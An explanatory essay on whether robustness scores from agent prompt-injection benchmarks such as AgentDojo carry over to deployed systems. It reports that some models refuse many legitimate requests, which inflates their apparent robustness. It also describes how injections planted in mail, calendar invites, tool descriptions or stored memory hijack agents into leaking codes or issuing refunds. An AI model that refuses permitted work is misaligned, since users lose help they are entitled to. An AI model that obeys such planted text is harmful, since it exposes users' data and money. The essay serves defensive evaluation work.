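# From benchmark to deployment: when measured robustness to attack holds for a different system

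## Attack suites and the systems they test

An AI system is robust to attack if it keeps doing what its developer and users intend while somebody tries to make it do something else. Researchers usually measure this with a fixed attack suite, or static benchmark, which is a set of attacks they write in advance and run unchanged against every system they test. The result is a percentage, which a company can quote when it describes a product as robust. But the product may differ from the tested system in its tools, data and memory, and whether the percentage is still informative depends on details it doesn't include.

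### Agents and the attacks on them

A language model by itself only reads and produces text. To let it send an e-mail or look up an order, developers wrap it in a program called a scaffold (some sources say harness). The scaffold gives the model a list of tools with a short description of each. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. A model that works in this loop is an agent. Two calendar assistants can use the same model but have quite different scaffolds. One might delete its working text after every request, while the other saves notes and reads them back the next week. The deployed system is everything that real users interact with, including the model, its scaffold, tools, permissions, memory and defences, and any human who checks its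 work.

A model receives instructions and data in the same form and has no formal way to tell them apart. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the central weakness of agents to this. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits the weakness by hiding instructions in material that the agent will read on a user's behalf. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message might contain text that tells the assistant to forward her bank statements to a stranger. If the assistant does so, the injection has worked, and she may never notice because the summary can still arrive on time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, calls this kind of attack agent hijacking in its technical post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

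In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a user asks a chatbot for help forging a prescription, the chatbot declines because its developer trained it to, and the user disguises the request until the chatbot complies. Testers also try to get past a model's safeguards to information it should not provide, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a guide to AI safety evaluations. A suite of jailbreaks does not test for injections, because none of its attacks reach the model through third-party material.

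An entry channel is any route by which an attacker's text can reach the model, such as an e-mail, a shared document, the output of a tool or a note in stored memory. Hotel reviews are one example, because anyone can write one and a travel assistant will read it. Benchmarks differ in the channel they use. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses three benchmarks. AgentDojo puts its attacks in the output of ordinary tools, MCPTox puts them in a tool's description, and Agent Security Bench offers the agent a malicious tool.

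A threat model states who the attackers are, what they want, what they know, and what access and resources they have. In *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026), the attacker controls a document, web page or database record that the agent will process, but has no access to the model's weights, the developer's standing instructions or the program that runs the agent. The attacker wants the agent to send a report to an outside address while still completing the user's task. A test built on this threat model would not cover an employee who can edit the standing instructions.

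An attack's success rate can depend heavily on what the attacker is assumed to know. Debenedetti and colleagues tried several versions of one attack against an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it used the correct names of the user and the model, 45.8% when it used neutral forms of address, and 23.2% when it used the wrong user name.

### The parts of a suite

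AgentDojo makes a good specimen because so many other groups have used it to compare models and defences. Its authors, at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, presented it at the NeurIPS 2024 conference. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and online banking. Each setting has a list of user tasks, which are legitimate requests, and a list of injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. Every user task meets every injection task from the same setting:

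| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 cases cover only 27 attacker goals, and the paper's main comparison of models used a single generic attack for all of them.

Karamchandani and colleagues divide each test in such a suite into six components. Here they are for a workspace case in which the user asks how many appointments she has on a certain day and the attacker wants to get a security code from her inbox.

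| Component | What it settles | In the calendar case |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The simulated world in which the agent acts | An inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive full of dummy data, with 24 tools |
| Attacker's objective | What the attacker is after | The security code, sent to the attacker's address |
| Policy | What counts as a violation | Implicit in the pairing: the user asked about appointments and authorised no such message |
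| Success criterion | What must happen for the attack to count | The code has gone to the attacker by the end of the run |
| Scorer | How each run gets its label | A short program that inspects the environment before and after |
| What the agent sees | The text that the model reads during the test | Standing instructions, the request, tool descriptions, and calendar data with the attack inside |

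The policy, the success criterion and the scorer are easy to confuse when reporting that an attack worked, and Agent Security Bench shows why they need separating. It counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses in words. Karamchandani and colleagues therefore also report a stricter count of the same behaviour, which leaves out any run with a refusal.

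### One case from request to score

Each AgentDojo user task comes with a reference list of the tool calls that solve it. The benchmark uses this list to place the attack in data the agent will read, such as the appointments in a calendar task. This placement is realistic because an outsider can add text to someone's calendar by sending an invitation.

The scaffold then passes the user's question to the model. The model calls the calendar tool, which returns the appointments with the attacker's text among them. The model may ignore the planted text and write its summary. It may find the security code in the inbox, mail it to the attacker and then summarize the appointments, so both the user and the attacker get what they wanted. It may also lose track of both tasks and complete neither.

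When a run ends, two small programs each return a yes or no. The utility check reads the model's answer and compares the environment before and after the run to decide whether the agent solved the user's task. The security check decides whether the attacker reached their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose programs over a second language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

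Two fractions then summarise the whole suite:

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** = cases in which the attacker reaches the goal ÷ all cases run with an attack.
- **Benign utility** = user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present ÷ all user tasks run without one.

The GPT-4o agent in the 2024 paper had an attack success rate (ASR) of 47.69% (300 of 629 cases) and a benign utility of 69%. An agent built on Cohere's Command R+ had an ASR of only 0.95% (6 cases), but its benign utility was about 25%. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injection, so incompetence may account for much of the low ASR. Both models are now old, and their scores are useful here only as a worked example. The paper also reports utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task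 without any side effect that the attacker wanted.

Whether AgentDojo counts as a fixed suite depends on how people run it. The AgentDojo paper describes it as "not a static test suite", and its design lets others add tasks, defences and adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to a particular defence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also contrasts it with static benchmarks, but because the simulated inbox or bank account changes as the agent acts, which does not make the attacks change. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a ready-made version from the UK AI Security Institute, comes with one built-in attack, so anyone who runs it on the default settings is running a fixed suite.

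AgentDojo's contents also change between releases. The 2024 paper had 6 injection tasks for the workspace suite and 629 combinations of tasks. Inspect Evals lists 14 injection tasks for that suite, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* counts over 900 combinations. The description "tested on AgentDojo" is therefore incomplete without the version and the name of the attack.

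### Why researchers keep using fixed suites

Cost is the most obvious reason to use an automated attack suite. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all 629 attack cases on GPT-4o cost about US$35, and running the 97 tasks without attacks cost about US$4. A team of human attackers costs far more and takes longer to organise. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that these benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

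A fixed suite is also repeatable. The starting data, attack text and scoring program stay the same, so a second laboratory can rerun the test and look for mistakes in it. CAISI's staff, for example, spent several days on AgentDojo, fixed bugs in its default scenarios and published the improved code. Reruns will not match exactly, because a model's output can vary between attempts and AgentDojo scores each attack on a single attempt.

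*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on the same four AgentDojo suites and judged them all by the same procedure, so easier attacks cannot explain why one model did better than another. Comparisons are weaker when other things vary. Inspect Evals reports an ASR of 31.4% for the same GPT-4o model that scored 47.69% in the original AgentDojo paper. Its version replaces the code that runs the agent and its tools, and it uses a later release of the tasks. It is unclear which of these changes accounts for the gap. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI institutes, lists scaffolding design among the extra considerations in evaluating agents.

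For a company maintaining a product, the most valuable use of an attack suite may be regression testing, which checks whether an update has brought back a fault that was already fixed. The age of the attacks hardly matters for this purpose. Suppose that a team rewrites its agent's standing instructions, reruns an old suite of 500 attacks, and finds that 15 now succeed where none did last month (invented numbers). Because the attacks have not changed, the team should look first at its rewrite, and it can do so before releasing the new version to customers.

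All of these uses concern attacks already in the suite, which is a serious limit. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against one model, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

### A support agent with a borrowed score

An invented company sells household goods online. Its support agent reads customer e-mail, looks up orders and can issue refunds. It also keeps notes across sessions, so that customers do not have to explain a problem twice. The company's website describes the agent as robust to prompt injection and cites an attack success rate of 2% (also invented) on a published suite. That rate comes from a different agent, which had no long-term memory and faced attacks only in tool outputs.

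Some of this evidence may carry over, because order records also reach the support agent as tool outputs. A customer who can write in the delivery-instructions field of an order form has a channel much like the ones in the suite. It is less clear how the evidence applies to e-mail, because an AgentDojo case has a trusted user and a hostile third party, whereas the customer whose request the support agent handles may also be the attacker. A refund request is legitimate or fraudulent depending on facts that the message may not contain.

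The notes pose a further problem because text that an attacker plants in one session could stay in memory until a later session in which the agent is about to issue a refund. AgentDojo, as described in 2024, did not cover even the simpler case in which a user gives an agent several tasks over time without clearing its context.

The channel an attack arrives through can matter a great deal. In Wang's experiments, DeepSeek Chat carried out the attacker's instructions in 0 of 24 runs when they came through stored memory and in 8 of 8 runs when they came in a tool's output. These are few runs from one simple set-up, and another model might show the opposite pattern. Still, an evaluator who tested only the memory channel would have given this model a perfect score. The support company has evidence only about tool outputs, so it doesn't know how its system would handle attacks through memory.

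Attacks that succeed 2% of the time against one agent may succeed at a different rate against the agent that answers a company's mail. Researchers call this a problem of external validity, which is the degree to which a result holds for systems, attacks and settings other than those tested.

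## What it takes for a test result to hold elsewhere

In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished between the internal and external validity of experiments in social settings. Campbell and Stanley (1963) applied the distinction to education in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research on Teaching*. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the observed difference. External validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. A trial might show convincingly that a reading course raised scores in one school without showing what the course would do for older pupils elsewhere.

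Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) kept both terms and also used construct validity, which is the degree to which what researchers did and measured represents the general concept they claim to study. Suppose a team adds an input filter to its agent and the ASR falls from 20% to 5% (invented numbers). If the team also changed the model that week, the filter may not have caused the fall, which is a problem of internal validity. If the benchmark's scorer misses some kinds of harm, a lower ASR may not mean that the agent is more robust, which is a problem of construct validity. If the filter works only on the kind of attack in the suite, it may do little for a different agent with different attackers, which is a problem of external validity.

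Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel argue that generalising a causal finding requires assumptions about all three. Without construct validity, for example, researchers cannot correctly name the cause or outcome they want to generalise.

Shadish and colleagues write that "validity is a property of inferences", and they reject the common habit of calling a benchmark itself valid. The same design can support a good inference in one case and a bad one in another. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, argued similarly in 2013 that people validate an interpretation and use of test scores. They do this by writing out each inference between the test performance and the eventual decision, and then checking whether each one holds. A written driving test may be good evidence that somebody knows the road signs but poor evidence that she can park.

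*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) applies this view to AI. In its example, a system accurately solves problems from the International Math Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because expert reasoning includes a good deal that the problems don't test. A claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

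Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish criteria, which researchers can measure directly, from constructs such as robustness, which researchers can only infer. The share of a suite's attacks that an agent resisted is a criterion. Some measurement theorists do not accept that validity depends on the claim, as Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge, although several professional bodies in educational and psychological testing endorse the idea. It is useful in practice because a benchmark that fails to support a broad claim can still support a narrower one, such as that one model resisted a certain set of attacks better than another did.

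### From a benchmark result to a claim about a product

Kane's method can be tried on the invented household-goods company, whose website calls its support agent robust because a different agent had an ASR of 2% on a published suite. To get from that number to that claim, the company needs at least five premises:

1. *The attacks reached the tested agent, and it resisted them.* This is false if a bug kept the planted text out of the model's input. It is also false if the agent tried to obey the attacks and was too weak to carry them out, as Debenedetti and colleagues suspected of some models.
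2. *The score measures robustness.* This is false if the scorer misses harms that matter, or if nobody has settled what a successful attack is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that research on attacking language models now studies less clearly defined problems than it used to.
3. *The suite's attacks are like those that the support agent will face.* This is false if real attackers use an entry channel that the suite left out, or if they revise their attacks once they see what the agent blocks.
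4. *The support agent reacts to such attacks as the tested agent did.* This is false if the two differ in any way that affects whether an attack works. The difference might be in the model, the tools, the permissions or, for this company, the notes that the agent keeps between sessions.
5. *An ASR of 2% is low enough for this use.* This is false if attacks are frequent or a single success is expensive. With 1,000 hostile e-mails a month (an invented number), a rate of 2% means about 20 successful attacks, and each could end in a fraudulent refund.

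If a premise is false, the company has no evidence for or against its claim, which could still be true. The support agent might be safer than the tested one, for instance because an employee approves every refund.

The argument is also weaker than any one of its premises. As an illustration, if an assessor gives each of the five premises a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 59%.

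### Splitting the gap into three parts

Two of these premises are about whether the attacks and the system are similar enough, and a little notation helps to keep them apart. Let R(s, A, m) be the ASR of system s under attacks A, when the measurement procedure m decides what counts as a success and how to count it. The published result is R(s₀, A₀, m₀). The company would like to know R(s₁, A₁, m₁), which is the rate for its own agent, under the attacks it will really face, with a count of the outcomes it cares about. The difference between the two rates is the sum of three parts:

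| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Change of system | R(s₁, A₀, m₀) − R(s₀, A₀, m₀) |
| Change of attacks | R(s₁, A₁, m₀) − R(s₁, A₀, m₀) |
| Change of measurement | R(s₁, A₁, m₁) − R(s₁, A₁, m₀) |

The three rows add up to R(s₁, A₁, m₁) − R(s₀, A₀, m₀) because the intermediate rates cancel, so the split is exact for any systems and attacks.

Each intermediate rate requires its own test. The easiest to get is usually R(s₁, A₀, m₀), which the company measures by running the published suite, unchanged, on its own agent. Without the intermediate tests, a gap between two scores, such as the 16 points between GPT-4o's two AgentDojo scores, has no clear explanation. Someone could run the newer agent code on the older tasks to find out how much of that gap came from the code.

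Measuring the same system differently can by itself produce a large gap in results. According to a blog post by the security specialist Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. When attackers had fifteen attempts, they succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. The models' rates differ by a factor of ten when both are measured over fifteen attempts, but they would look nearly equal if Opus 5's 2.0% were compared with Sol's single-attempt 3.1%.

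The sizes of the parts depend on which change comes first. Suppose that the published suite plants its attacks only in tool outputs, while real attackers send half of theirs that way and half through stored notes. With the measurement held fixed, the four possible tests might give these invented rates:

| | Published attacks | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tested agent (keeps no notes) | 2% | 1% |
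| Company's agent (keeps notes) | 4% | 17% |

The tested agent does better against the real attacks because half of them target notes it doesn't have. Attacks on the company's agent succeed 4% of the time in tool outputs and 30% of the time in its notes, for an average of 17%.

The total gap is 15 points, from 2% to 17%. If we change the system first, the system accounts for 2 points and the attacks for 13. If we change the attacks first, the attacks account for −1 point and the system for 16. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because most of the rise occurs only when the agent keeps notes and attackers use them.

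One could average over the possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Here it assigns 9 points to the system and 6 to the attacks. This gives a single answer, but it hides that the company could remove most of the problem either by dropping the notes or by blocking attacks that come through them. Anyone who publishes a split should at least state the order they used.

### Reweighting a result for a new setting

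Researchers can sometimes correct a result for a new setting without repeating the test. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out conditions under which this is legitimate. They complain that most writing on the subject lists threats, which are ways a generalisation might go wrong. Campbell and Stanley examined experimental designs for 12 such threats, and by 2002 the list had grown to 37, according to The Incidental Economist's *Methods*. Writers much less often state the assumptions that would allow a result to carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim attribute this partly to self-protection, because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism.

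Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. The researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, then:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment x rather than observing who takes it. P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York. To apply this transport formula, researchers multiply the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population, then add up the products.

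For attacks on an AI system, z can be the class of attack and y whether the attack succeeds. The evaluator multiplies each class's success rate in the suite by that class's share of the attacks in deployment, then adds the results.

The formula assumes that the rates within each group stay the same. In the trial, this means that among people of the same age, no other difference between the two cities affects how they respond. For attacks, it means that each class succeeds as often against the deployed system as it did against the tested one. Reweighting can therefore correct for a different mix of attacks, but not for a change in the system that alters these success rates. Pearl and Bareinboim represent each possible difference between two populations as an arrow in a causal diagram. If every part of the diagram might differ, the experiment in one population provides no information about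 the other.

They also show that reweighting by the wrong variable can make an estimate worse. Suppose the researchers didn't record age and used language skill in its place. Skill doesn't affect how well the treatment works, but it tends to vary with age. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply acquire the skill earlier, the treatment will work equally well in both. The uncorrected Los Angeles result is then the right estimate for New York, and reweighting by skill introduces an error. The researchers couldn't detect this from the skill data without the ages they didn't record.

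Attack classes can also mislead an evaluator who sorts attacks by topic, such as refunds or passwords, when their success depends on the attacker's skill. The success rate for refund attacks in the suite then reflects the skill of the people who wrote those examples. It would not hold for a deployment where better attackers write the refund attacks, however carefully the evaluator counts the topics.

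The simple formula also requires that the treatment not affect the grouping variable. Age meets this condition, and so does the channel an attacker chooses for an attack. Whether the agent opened an attachment fails it, because that depends on the agent's behaviour. Pearl and Bareinboim derive formulas for such cases that use different weights and need further assumptions.

### An invented case with three classes of attack

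Suppose a suite contains generic attacks that anyone could send to any agent, disguised attacks that look like ordinary business text, and tailored attacks written for this agent's tools. The numbers are invented, and the system and the measurement stay the same.

| Attack class | Success rate | Share of suite | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1% | 80% | 30% |
| Disguised | 10% | 18% | 40% |
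| Tailored | 40% | 2% | 30% |

The two mixes give these overall rates:

- Suite: 0.80 × 1% + 0.18 × 10% + 0.02 × 40% = 3.4%
- Deployment: 0.30 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% + 0.30 × 40% = 16.3%

The attack success rate is almost five times higher in deployment, even though the agent is no worse at resisting any class of attack. The suite's overall rate was low mainly due to its many generic attacks, perhaps included because they are the easiest to write.

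Even the 16.3% estimate holds only if the mix of attacks stays the same. Unlike New Yorkers' ages, that mix can change in response to the defense, because attackers can notice which methods work and choose those. An attacker who finds out that tailored attacks do best will send only those, and will succeed 40% of the time. Any mix of the three classes gives a rate between 1% and 40%, so a company that knows nothing about its attackers can say only that the rate is in that range.

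Reweighting also magnifies uncertainty about the rarer classes. In a suite of 500 attacks, only 10 would be tailored, and the 40% would come from 4 successes. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate would then run from about 12% to 74%. This uncertainty hardly affects the suite's overall figure, because tailored attacks have a weight of only 2%. They have a weight of 30% in the deployment figure, so this uncertainty alone gives that estimate a range of about 8% to 26%.

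The formula cannot give an overall rate when deployment includes a class of attack that the suite did not contain. Suppose that a fifth of the attacks in deployment come through stored notes, and that the other three classes keep their relative proportions. Those three contribute 0.8 × 16.3%, or about 13 points, to the overall rate, and the notes contribute 0.2 × u, where u is the success rate of attacks through notes. Because the suite included no such attacks, its data don't constrain u, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 13% to 33%. An attacker free to choose the best class would succeed between 40% and 100% of the time.

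Changing the weights can't supply the missing success rate for attacks through notes, because weights only represent how often each class occurs. Leaving the notes out and rescaling the other classes to 100% gives 16.3% again, but this assumes that attacks through notes succeed exactly as often as the average of the rest, and nothing in the suite supports that assumption. For a better estimate, the company needs either a test of the missing class or a sound reason to think that the agent's design rules such attacks out.

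Pearl and Bareinboim addressed situations where researchers can observe the new population but cannot experiment on it. A company usually can experiment, by attacking a copy of its own agent. Reweighting is still useful for making a rough estimate before such a test, or for showing how much a published figure depends on its mix of attacks.

### Exercises and real code

These examples are invented, but researchers have measured how far one kind of result falls short on more realistic material. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can defeat defences that protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them. An agent receives the code of a defence and has to produce altered images that get past it.

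An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), gives the details of the set-up. There are 24 exercises from a self-study course, whose authors rewrote defences from the research literature to make them as simple and easy to analyse as possible. Another 51 implementations come from code that accompanied research papers or that other researchers wrote to reproduce them. An agent breaks a defence if it pushes the classifier's accuracy below half of what it is on unaltered images. The published paper reports these shares of defences broken:

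| Attacker | Exercises | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |

The models are old by now, and the pattern in their results is more useful than the percentages, which are a poor guide to current models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.5 are only 4 points apart on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences, so no single correction factor would convert exercise scores into scores on real defences. In the earlier version, even the ranking changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises than Sonnet 3.5 (54% against 75%) but more real defences (21% against 13%), so someone who chose between them by exercise score would have picked the worse one for real code.

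Both columns use the same agents and measurement but different tasks. The two sets of tasks don't contain exactly the same defences, so some of the gap may come from which defences are in each set and some from how tidy the code is.

These results also don't show that the defences in real research code are more robust, because the agents often failed before they could seriously test a defence. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real implementations running in the form that the attack needed. It then computed usable gradients, which show how to alter an image, for 22, and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. An attacker who knew the old library would not have that difficulty.

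Research code is often messier and less documented than production code, which makes it harder to attack, but it is also much shorter, which makes it easier. Carlini and colleagues therefore do not treat it as representative of production code, and their results do not show whether the same agents would do better or worse there.

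## Whether the score measures robustness in the first place

The household-goods company's argument depended on the published score measuring robustness. If it doesn't, the 2% misrepresents even the agent the researchers tested, and adjusting it for a different system can't fix that. One way to check is to change a detail of the test that doesn't affect the attack and see whether the score changes.

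### The same attack with a different tool name

Karamchandani and colleagues call a change to a benchmark threat-preserving if it alters only the text that the model reads. The environment, the attacker's objective, the policy, the success criterion and the scorer all stay as they were. The new wording may differ in meaning from the old, but it may not alter the attack itself, for instance by deleting the injected instruction. Threat-preserving representation sensitivity is the resulting change in ASR:

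Δ_T(B, m) = ASR(T(B), m) − ASR(B, m)

Here B is the benchmark, m is the model and T is the change. In Agent Security Bench, for example, one malicious tool has the name DNSPoisoning, and the researchers renamed it DNSConfiguration. The attacker's goal and the scoring rule were the same under both names. They chose new names from a fixed vocabulary without looking at how models responded to them, and made 28,904 runs across three benchmarks. These were the main results, with changes in percentage points:

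| Benchmark and change | Model | ASR before | ASR after | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench: neutral names for malicious tools | GPT-5-mini | 36.67% | 48.34% | +11.67 (4.44 to 19.07) |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.85% | 34.06% | +13.21 (6.33 to 21.10) |
| MCPTox: alarming names for tools with poisoned descriptions | GPT-5-mini | 32.02% | 21.02% | −11.00 (−15.60 to −6.57) |
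| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.03% | 4.92% | −4.11 (−7.55 to −0.99) |
| AgentDojo: alarming wording for an ordinary tool that the attack misuses | GPT-4o-mini | 22.74% | 22.24% | −0.50 (−3.65 to 2.51) |

The Agent Security Bench rates use the stricter count, which leaves out any run with a refusal.

On the first two benchmarks, alarming names went with lower ASRs. A control experiment only partly supports the obvious explanation, that models avoid tools with words like "poisoning" in their names. MCPTox's original names were short words such as "stone" and "fish", while the alarming replacements were longer, with more parts and different capitalisation. Karamchandani and colleagues therefore tested harmless names that matched the alarming ones in length, capitalisation and number of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text). With GPT-5-mini, the harmless names lowered the ASR by 8.54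 points, most of the 11.00-point fall seen with the alarming names. With Haiku 4.5, they lowered it by only 0.16 points. Threat words may have more effect on Haiku 4.5, but its ASR was so low to begin with that the evidence is inconclusive.

Chance also accounts for some of the change in scores. Two of the spelling-only versions of MCPTox were identical, byte for byte, yet GPT-5-mini's ASR fell by 0.99 points on one and 3.12 on the other. A shift of 11 points is much larger than this variation.

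AgentDojo's ASR hardly changed, so not every benchmark is this sensitive, although the researchers tested only one model on it. Benign utility fell by 5.36 points, from 33.93% to 28.57%, on tasks that need the renamed tool. But it rose by 5.24 points on tasks that don't use the tool, and nothing in the experiment explains that rise. Karamchandani and colleagues therefore call the fall suggestive rather than established.

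DNSConfiguration may sound like a different tool from DNSPoisoning, not just a less dangerous one. The researchers concede this. They tried to build a control with neutral names that kept each tool's apparent function, but only 10 of 30 candidate names passed a blind check, so they never ran it. This matters less for Agent Security Bench, because an attacker who supplies a malicious tool also chooses its name and has no reason to choose an alarming one. On that view, the neutral names are the more realistic test, and the original benchmark understates what an attacker could achieve by about 12 to 13 points.

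The experiment doesn't show whether renaming tools would change which of two models looks more robust, because every score could change without changing the ranking.

### A high score for a constant answer

Another check is to calculate the score a useless strategy would get. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model labels each record of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. R-Judge tests judgement rather than resistance to attack, but the same calculation applies to any filter that must distinguish attacks from ordinary text.

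R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose that a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything, and let p be the share of records that are unsafe. The program catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, because that is the share of all records for which "unsafe" is correct. Substituting these values gives:

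F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored did worse, with F1 between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but its F1 was 0.702, barely above the program's.

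This happens because F1 gives no direct credit for labelling a safe record correctly. The advantage of the constant answer also grows with p. In a collection that is 90% attacks, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have an F1 of about 0.95. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records, so the same program would score 0.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians have known about this property of F1 for years, and their contribution is to show how much it matters on a benchmark that people use.

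ASR has a similar weakness, since an agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. Current models show a milder form of this problem. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that try to deceive agents as a con artist would deceive a person, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 7.1% of evaluations. The model also refused 32.1% of requests that verification had confirmed were legitimate. For MiniMax-M3, the rates were 14.3% and 51.2%. Some of the resistance may therefore come from a general reluctance to act, which would lead customers to complain once the agent was deployed.

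### Benchmarks that rank models differently

If several benchmarks measured one property called safety, they should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with two other benchmarks on 18 models released in 2024 and 2025. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows injected instructions, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks that a user requests. Here are five of the models, with their ranks among the 18. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

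| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised | InjecAgent: injections resisted | AgentHarm: harmful tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.80 (5th) | 0.34 (16th) | 0.35 (15th) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint 17th) |

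A developer who chose by AgentHarm alone would pick Llama-3.1-8B, which followed most of the injected instructions in InjecAgent.

The researchers at first thought they had found a trade-off, because models that recognised harmless behaviour well seemed worse at declining harmful tasks. Across seven models, the rank correlation between the R-Judge and AgentHarm columns was −0.64, on a scale where −1 means opposite orders and +1 means the same order. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The result for 18 models isn't stable either. When the researchers left out one developer's models, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

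Wang and colleagues argue that these benchmarks test different things, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. A model may be good at declining a user's harmful request and bad at ignoring a stranger's instructions on a web page. They don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid. The disagreement counts only against using one benchmark's score as a substitute for another's, or as a measure of safety in general.

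Benchmarks that test the same kind of robustness should agree, but there is less evidence that they do. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test resistance to injection, but the researchers had AgentDojo results for only five models, too few to show whether the two agree. AgentHarm scores did correlate with scores on a separate jailbreak test, at +0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so this is some evidence that they measure a common property.

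### What reviews of benchmarks have found

These faults extend beyond a few benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Few of the benchmarks concern security, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that were read twice.

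Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked at 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only for risks the designers already knew about, using triggers chosen in advance, typically something like a fixed list of jailbreaks. And 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on how often a yes-or-no outcome occurred, as ASR does.

A yes-or-no count of successful attacks gives a leaked lunch appointment the same weight as an emptied bank account. Suppose two hypothetical agents both have an ASR of 2%, but a successful attack causes a loss of $10 on the first and $5,000 on the second. The expected loss from a hundred attacks would be $20 for the first agent and $10,000 for the second. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for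 their levels. They also recommend calling a benchmark result an observed frequency rather than a probability, because it describes how a model responded to certain prompts, not how likely the model is to cause harm in use.

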